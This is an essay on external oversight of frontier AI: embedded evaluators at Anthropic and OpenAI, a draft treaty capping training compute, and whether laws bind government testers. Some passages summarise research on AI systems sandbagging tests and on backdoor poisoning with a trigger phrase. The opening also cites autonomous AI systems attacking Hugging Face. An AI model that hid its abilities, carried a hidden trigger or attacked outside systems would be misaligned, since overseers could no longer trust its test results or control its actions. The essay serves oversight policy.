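Outside testers often see a model only once it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. It cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That attack arose much earlier in development. Experts who work inside a company can follow training as it happens, read the code and question staff. They could also help a monitoring body by labelling power readings correctly and watching a developer repeat part of a run.

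Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit such experts in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

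OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked assessors in September to allow time for fixing problems before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give details of the separate agreements.

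| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six staff; no veto; redactions only in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
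| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; nothing published about internal-only models; full report to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI keeps more control than Anthropic. It approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak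 to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Even close access may leave outsiders with little they can check. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They could state their main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. For that assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms gave it. METR did disagree with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, although it agrees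 that the risk of catastrophe was low.

A reader who trusts METR can learn something from this, but a rival government would have less reason to accept a conclusion when it cannot see the evidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even METR is independent enough, because it is small, its staff have social ties with AI company employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Payment can also tie an evaluator to a company. METR took no payment for its stay, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

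Many of these weaknesses come from voluntary access. A law could give inspectors a permanent right of entry, public funding and unredacted evidence, but they would still not know about a data centre that the company had not declared. They would also have to compare companies to judge whether the cap was right. METR tried not to invite such comparisons in its report on the four developers.

### What the body would still have to train

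If governments lend the body frontier models, it does not need to spend 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP building an investigator. Declared runs can provide the calibration data up to the cap. The body could still use a run above the cap to test a new method before developers adopt it, but it could probably do without one if it lowered the cap on a schedule. The objection to training therefore holds for the two largest items on the body's list.

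Existing or borrowed models would not remove the body's need for smaller training runs. The body would still need to update its classifiers for new chips and repeat segments of declared runs. The draft treaty would allow both, though the repeats might need approval. The body would also need to fine-tune models to find out what a determined thief could make them do, and the most thorough of these tests would exceed the draft's limit on post-training.

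The body could order developers to do this work on their own chips while inspectors watched. It would then need fewer computers and staff, but it would have to trust hardware controlled by the company under inspection. The legal problem would also remain, since a fine-tuning run above the limit is as illegal for the developer as for the body. Unless the treaty permits somebody to make such runs, the body has to test models less thoroughly than someone who stole them would.

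## A draft treaty that caps training and lets its technical body grant exceptions

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the monitoring body grant exceptions, even for training above the cap. This power might allow the body to train models itself, but no clause explicitly permits or forbids this, so the answer depends on how several articles are interpreted together.

The draft exists in two versions. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency that does most of the inspecting itself. The later version, a paper from November 2025, leaves much of the inspecting to the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) to coordinate them. MIRI still presented the paper as its example of such an agreement in May 2026, and the paper's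 main text appeared in conference proceedings in July.

The web version describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". Both versions leave many details to unfinished annexes, and the drafters expect governments to divide the subject among several treaties. Some gaps in the wording may therefore be oversights, but governments negotiating from this text would still have to close them.

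### The limits and the reasons for them

Both versions use the same limits, which the drafters call guesses. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about three times the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters thought models trained below the cap with the methods of that time would be safe, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved.

The lower cap on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, targets models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could forbid large modifications. The draft therefore counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

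The draft treaty would let anyone keep computing power equal to at most 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Running low-precision arithmetic at half of full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the cap. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the approval threshold by accident, and a banned run on a few unregistered chips would be impractically slow.

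### What each article allows

Article II defines a training run broadly enough to cover recomputation, even though recomputation produces nothing new. The definition has no exception for tests. It also has no rule for adding runs together, so it is unclear whether 100 repeated segments count as one run.

In Article IV, each Party agrees not to train above the caps and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The preamble defines the Parties as the states that conclude the agreement, so the CTB is not a Party. Whether it is an entity within a Party's jurisdiction may depend on where it keeps its computers.

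Other rules in Article IV are not limited to Parties. For any run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on a whitelist that the CTB maintains. As written, these rules would require a CTB calibration run of that size to have both approvals and keep to the whitelist.

The whitelist could defeat the purpose of a calibration run, because the CTB would most want to test new training methods, which are not yet on the list. If it added a method in order to test it, every developer could use that method in approved runs. A carve-out might solve this, but the carve-out clause mentions only a run's size and approval.

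That clause lets the CTB authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow runs above the cap under CTB oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² FLOP and the cap. The clause does not restrict who may carry out these activities.

Fine-tuning a model to learn what a thief could make it do is clearly a safety evaluation. A calibration run is harder to classify because the CTB would be creating a new model, but the Director-General could approve it as one of the "other activities". However, the phrase "with CTB oversight" suggests that the drafters were thinking of training done by someone other than the CTB.

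The clause also leaves a gap for post-training. It mentions runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but not the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which the most thorough capability tests would exceed. Read strictly, the clause would let the CTB authorise a very large new model but not a fairly large fine-tuning run. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that, and a court would probably treat the sizes in the clause as examples.

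Article VII comes closest to requiring the body to train models. Its methods for checking how chips are used include "rerunning of declared workloads, coordinated by the CTB", and some declared workloads will be training runs. In the web version, the reruns take place at one of the agency's own facilities. The paper only requires the CTB to coordinate them, so American or Chinese inspectors could run them, or the developer could do so under supervision. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described chip owners giving inspectors enough information to repeat a small piece of the work elsewhere, which implies using chips that the owner does not control.

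Article VII also has the CTB lead research into better ways of monitoring chips. The drafters kept this task broad because changes in AI could make today's methods useless. Training a workload classifier falls easily within this task.

#### Banned research

Article VIII could restrict the body even when its training runs are small. It covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with training methods designed to evade the FLOP limits. Inspectors have good reasons to do both kinds of research. To test whether a classifier can catch cheating, someone has to invent ways to cheat, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. Calibration can also involve testing better training methods.

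Much of this research takes little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP to develop. The CTB could therefore discover a dangerous improvement without any run that needs approval.

A division of the CTB decides which restricted research is banned and which may continue under monitoring. Each Party has a representative in this division, so the CTB could not easily rule on its own work in secret. If the division banned a line of research, Article VIII would forbid the Parties from funding or hosting it. The CTB depends on the Parties for money and premises, so it would have to stop that research even if the article did not bind it directly.

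#### Tests and shared information

Article XIII lets the CTB require tests of models from declared runs and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. Its staff run the tests at "CTB facilities" or in monitored data centres, so the drafters evidently expect the body to have computers. The article leaves the choice of test methods to the CTB and does not mention fine-tuning. In their notes, Scher and colleagues expect the CTB to learn how models' abilities rise with FLOP by reviewing the runs that developers declare. They seem to have planned for calibration without the CTB training any models itself.

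If the CTB trained a model above the cap, it might have to share the weights with the United States and China. Article X requires it to give both governments all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. The article's examples are declarations, inspection results and other material relevant to compliance, and a government could argue that a calibration model's weights count too. Article XIII denies Parties access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it was written with developers' models in mind. The CTB would need a clear rule before training such a model, because the two governments entitled to its information are also the ones best able to exploit the model.

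### Two readings of the draft

A lawyer for the CTB would argue that it may train models. The Parties promised not to exceed the caps, and the CTB is not a Party. Articles VII and XIII give it work that involves training, and assigning a job normally implies permission to do what the job requires. If a run above the cap still needed permission, the CTB could grant itself a carve-out, since the carve-out clause does not exclude the CTB's own activities.

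A government that objected would reply that the CTB is only the Parties acting together, and that if no Party may train above the cap alone, they may not do so jointly. Under Article III, the Parties "constitute the coalition" and the CTB is one of the coalition's organs. Scher's description of the CTB as a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries also supports this view, though he leaves the design of such bodies open. The argument is weaker against the web version, in which the Parties establish a separate agency.

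The objecting government could also cite Article I, which allows only Parties to operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Read literally, this bars the CTB from operating such chips if it is independent enough to escape the ban in Article IV. That reading goes too far, because Article XIII assumes that the CTB has facilities for testing models, and the passage in Article I seems to concern countries outside the treaty. The CTB would still have to explain any claim to be separate from the Parties under Article IV but part of them under Article I.

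The dispute matters little for most of the CTB's work. It mainly affects calibration above the cap and the most thorough fine-tuning tests. Classifiers and light capability tests need no approval on either reading, and for a run between 10²² FLOP and the cap, the CTB can ask the American and Chinese inspectors to sign.

### Whether a treaty binds the organisation it creates

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules for reading a treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 31, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The ordinary meaning of "Party" favours the CTB, but the draft's purpose favours it only for some runs. The draft is meant to stop dangerous models from being built, which counts against a run above the cap. According to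 its preamble, the agreement also relies on the ability to verify compliance, which counts in favour of recomputation.

A treaty normally binds only those who agree to it. This treaty would create the CTB, but the CTB would not sign it. In a 1980 opinion about a World Health Organization office in Egypt, the International Court of Justice said that international organisations can have obligations under general international law, their own constitutions and the agreements they join. The treaty would be the CTB's constitution, so the CTB would have to obey any rule in it that applies to the CTB. Whether the ban in Article IV applies to the CTB is a separate question.

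The absence of a ban on CTB training would not be enough to permit it, because the CTB would also have to show that training is part of its job. A state may generally do whatever international law does not forbid, but an organisation has only the powers that its members give it. Those powers need not all be written down. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found that the United Nations could claim compensation for harm to its staff, although its Charter does not mention such claims, because the power was essential to its duties. In 1996 the court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question lay outside that organisation's functions.

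The CTB could easily show that recomputation, which Article VII lists, is essential, and could show the same fairly easily for fine-tuning during tests. A calibration run above the cap would be much harder to justify, since the CTB could learn a good deal from declared runs and could lower the cap on a schedule instead. The CTB would need an explicit exemption for such a run.

#### The country that hosts the computers

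Suppose Switzerland joined the treaty and the CTB kept its chips there. Switzerland would have promised not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to train above the cap, and in ordinary usage those entities include an organisation with a building in Geneva. If the treaty had no carve-out for the CTB, Switzerland would have to stop the CTB from training above the cap or break its promise.

Host countries usually give international organisations immunity from lawsuits, searches and seizures. The founding treaties of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate provide for the immunities those bodies need to do their work. Neither version of the MIRI draft has such a clause or specifies where the body would be based, although a separate agreement could do both.

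Immunity would protect the CTB from Swiss police without making the run lawful. Similarly, American officials may not enter the United Nations headquarters in New York without the Secretary-General's consent, but American law applies inside except where an agreement provides otherwise. If Switzerland granted the CTB full immunity, it would have no practical way to keep its promise under Article IV. The simplest solution would be for the treaty to state which CTB runs the host may permit.

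The governments that control the CTB could also be liable. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under Article 61, a member state is responsible if it avoids its own obligation by causing an organisation to do something the state itself may not do. The articles are not a binding treaty, but they would give other governments a strong argument if Washington and Beijing used the CTB to train a model that neither could lawfully train alone.

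### Who controls the exceptions

Even if the carve-out clause covers the CTB's own training runs, the CTB would be asking itself for permission. The only outside check is the council above it, whose members and voting rules differ between the two versions.

| | Web version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected members | The United States and China at first |
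| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency approves; 30 days without a reply counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing |
| Exception above the cap | Two thirds of the council must vote for it | The CTB decides; either country can veto |
| Lasting change to the cap | A majority of council members voting | Both countries must agree |

In the web version, *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote, or ten of the fifteen members. The agency would have to persuade a wide range of countries that its run was justified. The United States and China could not use the agency as a joint laboratory unless eight other members agreed. But the ten elected members could authorise a run even if all five permanent members objected. A country with nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI chips might refuse to sign a treaty that allowed this.

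Changing the cap is easier than granting an exception to it. A change needs only a majority of the members who vote, and ten members are enough for a valid meeting, so six states could raise the cap. An agency that failed to win the ten votes needed for an exception for its own run might propose a higher cap instead. That would be more dangerous, because every developer could then train larger models too.

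Because the paper gives the United States and China each a veto over exceptions, neither could get the CTB to train a model that served only its own interests. But other countries have no vote on exceptions, so they could not stop a run that both governments wanted. Either government could also use its veto to protect its own companies, for example by blocking a fine-tuning test that might reveal a dangerous ability in one of their models.

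In the web version, the agency cannot exceed the cap until the council votes to allow it, whereas under the paper's rules the CTB can authorise a carve-out and proceed unless somebody vetoes it. The paper's clause sets no waiting period, so a run could begin before either government had examined the plan. The paper is stricter about smaller runs, which both countries' inspectors must approve before training starts. The web version's rule for smaller runs may not apply to the agency's own. If it did, the agency would report them to itself, and 30 days without a reply would count as approval.

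The Director-General could also try to avoid a vote. In both versions, this official can change the FLOP limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. The clause does not require the change to be a reduction. With 3,000 H100s, the body could finish a calibration run at three times the cap before the council had to approve the higher limit. Under the paper's rules, the United States or China could veto the change as soon as they learned of it. The problem would be removed if the Director-General could only lower the limits in an emergency.

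A government that lost a vote on an exception would have few lawful ways out of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide or with every party's consent. It may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms their obligations. A training run allowed under a written exception would be unlikely to qualify, because the treaty provides for it. The draft's exit clause requires a year's notice and the removal or destruction of the country's large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months' notice and warns that states may break an agreement if it is too hard to leave.

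Under either set of rules, the Director-General both decides whether an activity is safe and runs the body that wants to carry it out. Council members need their own experts to challenge that judgment. In the paper's version, the United States and China each maintain a separate verification effort, so both would probably have such experts. In the web version, many of the elected members would have to rely on the agency's own account of why its run was safe.

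## What AI oversight bodies train today and whether the law covers them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office are among the government bodies that test advanced AI models today. AISI has published a good deal about the models it trains, but much less is public about any training by the other two.

### What the British institute trains

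AISI belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests companies' models by agreement and does its own research. It says its budget is about £66 million a year.

Some of that research involves training models from scratch. In 2025 AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, on data poisoning, in which someone publishes harmful documents online in the hope that a developer will train on them. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with documents that made the model produce gibberish whenever it met a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

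The researchers had to train their own models for this study because it examined what happens during pre-training. Their largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. The result also makes borrowed models look riskier, because a company could unknowingly lend inspectors a model in which an outsider had planted a trigger.

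AISI also worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, on models that lack dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but largely failed. Training one of these models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is also above the draft's approval threshold. The longest fine-tuning run took only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

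*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, gives the strongest published reason for a tester to train models. Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which hid what they could do, and a second team had to work out which ones. The second team could not reliably tell from the models' answers alone. Fine-tuning the sandbagging models, even on a single correct demonstration, restored their full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method is a poor way to identify sandbagging. It is still a good way to find out how capable a model is, which is what a monitoring body mostly needs to know. However, the researchers built the sandbagging models themselves, and fine-tuning might work less well on a model that learned to hide its abilities during ordinary training.

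AISI does some of its work on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, that work includes the poisoning study, though Anthropic has far more chips and may have trained the largest models. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists 5,444 Nvidia H100-class chips in the machine. At 40% of full speed, all the chips together would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five days, and a calibration run at three times the cap would take 16 days. Britain therefore already owns the hardware for a run that the draft would ban, but AISI shares it with academic researchers, who would lose access during a run that used the whole machine.

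### What is known about the American and European bodies

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, using 19 benchmarks to measure how well they solved problems and how easily an attacker could misdirect them. These tests involved running the models (inference), not training them. CAISI also tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, but it has published little about whether it fine-tunes them or what chips it uses.

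CAISI's budget might rule out a calibration run before any law did. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. At the rental prices used earlier, one run at three times the draft treaty's cap would cost about half that amount.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more than 125 staff and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside teams to build tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published the same year, calls for companies to use fine-tuning when they test their own models. This arrangement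 leaves much of the training to companies and contractors. There is little public information about any models the office trains itself, and its spending on computing is hard to tell because its funding comes from the Commission's wider budget.

Current practice therefore supports part of the earlier list of what a monitoring body would train. AISI fine-tunes models for capability tests, but its larger runs are for safety research, which was not on the list. None of these bodies has published work on repeating declared runs or building workload classifiers, but they have no declared runs to check, so their practice can't show how much of that work a real inspectorate would need.

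### Which laws would cover an overseer's own training

The laws and bills below differ in what triggers their duties, and this often matters more than whether they mention public bodies.

| Law or bill | What triggers it | Does it cover an oversight body's own training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a general-purpose model on the market, or an AI system into use | It names public bodies, but training for internal use mostly falls outside |
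| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably not for state bodies; not for federal ones |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Much as in California |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Dangerous traits, and a pause from 10²⁵ operations | Depends on the words "person" and "entity" |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Being a "frontier developer" | Unlikely if the bill keeps its first draft's revenue test |
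| MONITOR Act (bill) | Releasing an advanced model | Probably not if the model stays inside the agency |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developing frontier models | Unclear |

#### The European Union

The AI Act is the only one of these that plainly includes the government. Its definition of a provider covers a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model. But the developer of a general-purpose model is a provider only if it places the model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. An AI Office that trained a model to calibrate its rules and kept it in-house would therefore not be a provider.

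The Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold does not change this. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but the extra duties fall on the provider, so nobody has them if there is no provider. A run of that size would take the whole of Isambard-AI 53 days, so a European government with a similar machine could plausibly carry one out.

Two other exclusions would be of limited help to an inspectorate. The Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A body that also passed its findings to a market regulator would struggle to claim this exclusion. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, which covers AISI-style poisoning experiments but not a model that inspectors use to catch violators.

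Smaller tools can fall under the Act even if they never reach the market. An AI system counts as put into service if a developer supplies it for the developer's own use, so a workload classifier that the AI Office built for its inspectors would be covered. The classifier would face few duties in practice, because the heavier ones apply to listed high-risk uses, and reading a data centre's power meter is not obviously one of them. Fine-tuning a model during tests is also unlikely to make the tester its provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the most thorough test considered earlier used 14%.

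If the AI Office put a large model on the market, the Commission, which the Office is part of, would have to police itself, because Article 88 gives it exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For AI systems, by contrast, the European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate EU authority, oversees the Union's own institutions and can fine them.

#### California and New York

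SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law requires developers to report serious incidents and publish information about their models, with further requirements for the largest companies, but it does not forbid the training.

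California's courts have traditionally read general words like "person" to exclude public agencies when including them would interfere with the government's powers. The state's AI law therefore probably would not cover a state inspectorate that trained a model. It would not cover CAISI either, because a state cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress allows it. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so California might one day host large public training runs that the law does not clearly cover.

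New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now follows the California law closely. The version that legislators passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Legislators had evidently considered who besides companies might train a large model, but they wrote no exemption for government testers, most likely because no government tester was anywhere near the threshold.

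#### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. A news report on ArcaMax puts the threshold at $500 million for "large" frontier developers, which have more duties. An agency funded by Congress has no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it would not meet either definition, no matter how large a model it trained. A government corporation that sells services, as the Postal Service does, might meet them.

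Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The act would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's favourable analysis, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Under the earlier draft, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a regulator in the same department held the power to suspend, stopping a dangerous CAISI training run would require one part of the department to overrule another. The Director-General in MIRI's draft treaty has a similar conflict of interest.

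Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two newer proposals that would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. An inspectorate does not normally release its test models, so it could probably train them without approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. If an evaluator ordered a fine-tuning run on the company's chips and the resulting model broke into someone's network, it might be unclear whether the company or the government was the developer. Victims can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented, so they would have good reason to sue the company.

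### Does "no person or entity" include the government?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September, comes closest of these bills to an actual ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Whether the prohibition binds the new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would enforce it depends on what "person" and "entity" mean.

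The bill would cover systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, and would make reckless violations crimes. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design biological weapons and deceiving humans among the traits.

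Suppose the bill passes, and the department suspects that a company has trained its model to hide what it knows about pathogens. Department staff obtain a copy and fine-tune it, much as the AISI team did with its sandbagging models, until it gives useful advice on designing a pathogen. The staff may then have broken the law themselves, because they possess a system with a banned trait and have arguably developed it.

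A court would probably begin with *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. The Postal Service wanted to challenge a company's patent on a way of handling undeliverable mail, using a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The justices held, six to three, that a federal agency is not a "person" for this purpose. They relied on a long-standing presumption that the word excludes the government. The Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes, fits the presumption because its entry for "person" lists individuals, companies and associations but no governments. Contrary text or context can defeat the presumption, but the justices found none strong enough in this case.

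That case was about who may use a procedure. An older decision, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), is closer to the Sanders and Casar bill because it concerned a prohibition. Under the statute in *Nardone*, "no person" could intercept a message and reveal its contents without the sender's permission. Federal agents had tapped telephones to catch smugglers, and the government argued that the statute did not apply to them. The Supreme Court held that it did. The Court explained that the presumption in the government's favor applies mainly where a law would take away an established right of the state, or where applying the law to officials would be absurd, such as enforcing a speed limit against a police officer chasing a criminal.

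The department could hardly claim an established right to train dangerous models. It could argue that applying the ban to its own work would be absurd, and for the pathogen test this is a good argument. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency must "monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle for dangerous capabilities", which it can't do properly if looking for a capability is a crime. The argument gets weaker as the department's projects get more ambitious. Under the summary, the agency would *supervise* the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence, which suggests that companies do the technical work while officials watch. None of these duties requires the department to build a new model with banned traits, and a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it.

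#### What "entity" adds

The word "entity" weakens the department's position. In ordinary English an agency is an entity, and the Dictionary Act has no definition that narrows the word. Immigration law forbids a "person or other entity" to employ people who are not authorised to work, and then states that "entity" includes one in any branch of the federal government. Either side could cite this example, because it shows that the word can cover an agency but also that Congress once thought this worth stating explicitly.

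Other evidence suggests that the sponsors had companies in mind. Under the summary, an entity that violates the ban faces the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution by a court, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Congress is unlikely to have meant the first penalty for a Cabinet department. A bill on data centres that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) published in March uses "entity" for whoever owns or operates a site, along with anyone who controls them or is under common control with them. Those terms come from company law, though governments own data centres too.

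The reported wording also differs between the two bans. The summary uses "person or entity" for the ban on superintelligence, while Reason's account of the ban on precursor traits uses only "person". If the statute contained the same difference, a court might conclude that the department must not build superintelligence but may handle models with the lesser traits, which would be a fairly sensible but unintended result.

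The bill's definitions of "person" and "entity" could override all of this, but the summary doesn't include them. If a person includes any entity, public or private, the department would need an exemption to run the pathogen test, or even to keep a borrowed model that had failed one. If both words cover only private organisations, the department could legally build what it exists to prevent, limited only by its budget and its list of duties. Congress would do better to specify which tests the department may perform and forbid it from doing anything else the bill bans.

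The department's contractors would face more legal risk than the department. A private laboratory is a "person" on any reading of the law, and so are a cloud company that rents chips to the department and the company's engineers. A court that excused the department would not necessarily excuse its contractors, and if the department is a "person" too, paying them might count as funding a banned system. An agency that hires outside testers, as the AI Office does, would therefore need an exception that covers named helpers, as Britain has done for testing image models for child abuse material.

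#### The pause

The bill also contains a temporary pause that looks more like a training cap. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start immediately and end when the department has a full staff and clear rules. Companies that build advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

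A calibration run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's draft treaty would ban without an exception, is less than a third of this limit. The department could do it during the pause, provided the model showed none of the precursor traits. That condition might well be harder to meet than the FLOP limit. One of the traits, according to Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors say that today's models can automate it. A body that trains a model to find out what it can do does not know beforehand whether the model will be legal, as it would if the law limited only FLOP.

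### Arguments about how much the government should be able to do

Supporters of a strong public body argue that rules are worth little without staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan to require models to pass government-backed tests. It says the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with new releases. The plan relies on private assessors, a profession that would have to be built from nothing. The institute thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine.

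Others would prefer that the government supervise a market of private testers. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the policy group Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act and wants competing private verifiers that are accountable for real-world results. Competition could attract engineers who would not work for a government salary. But if companies choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers' independence is open to the same doubts as that of embedded evaluators. Private testing would not solve the legal problem either, because the verifiers would be "persons" with no presumption to protect them.

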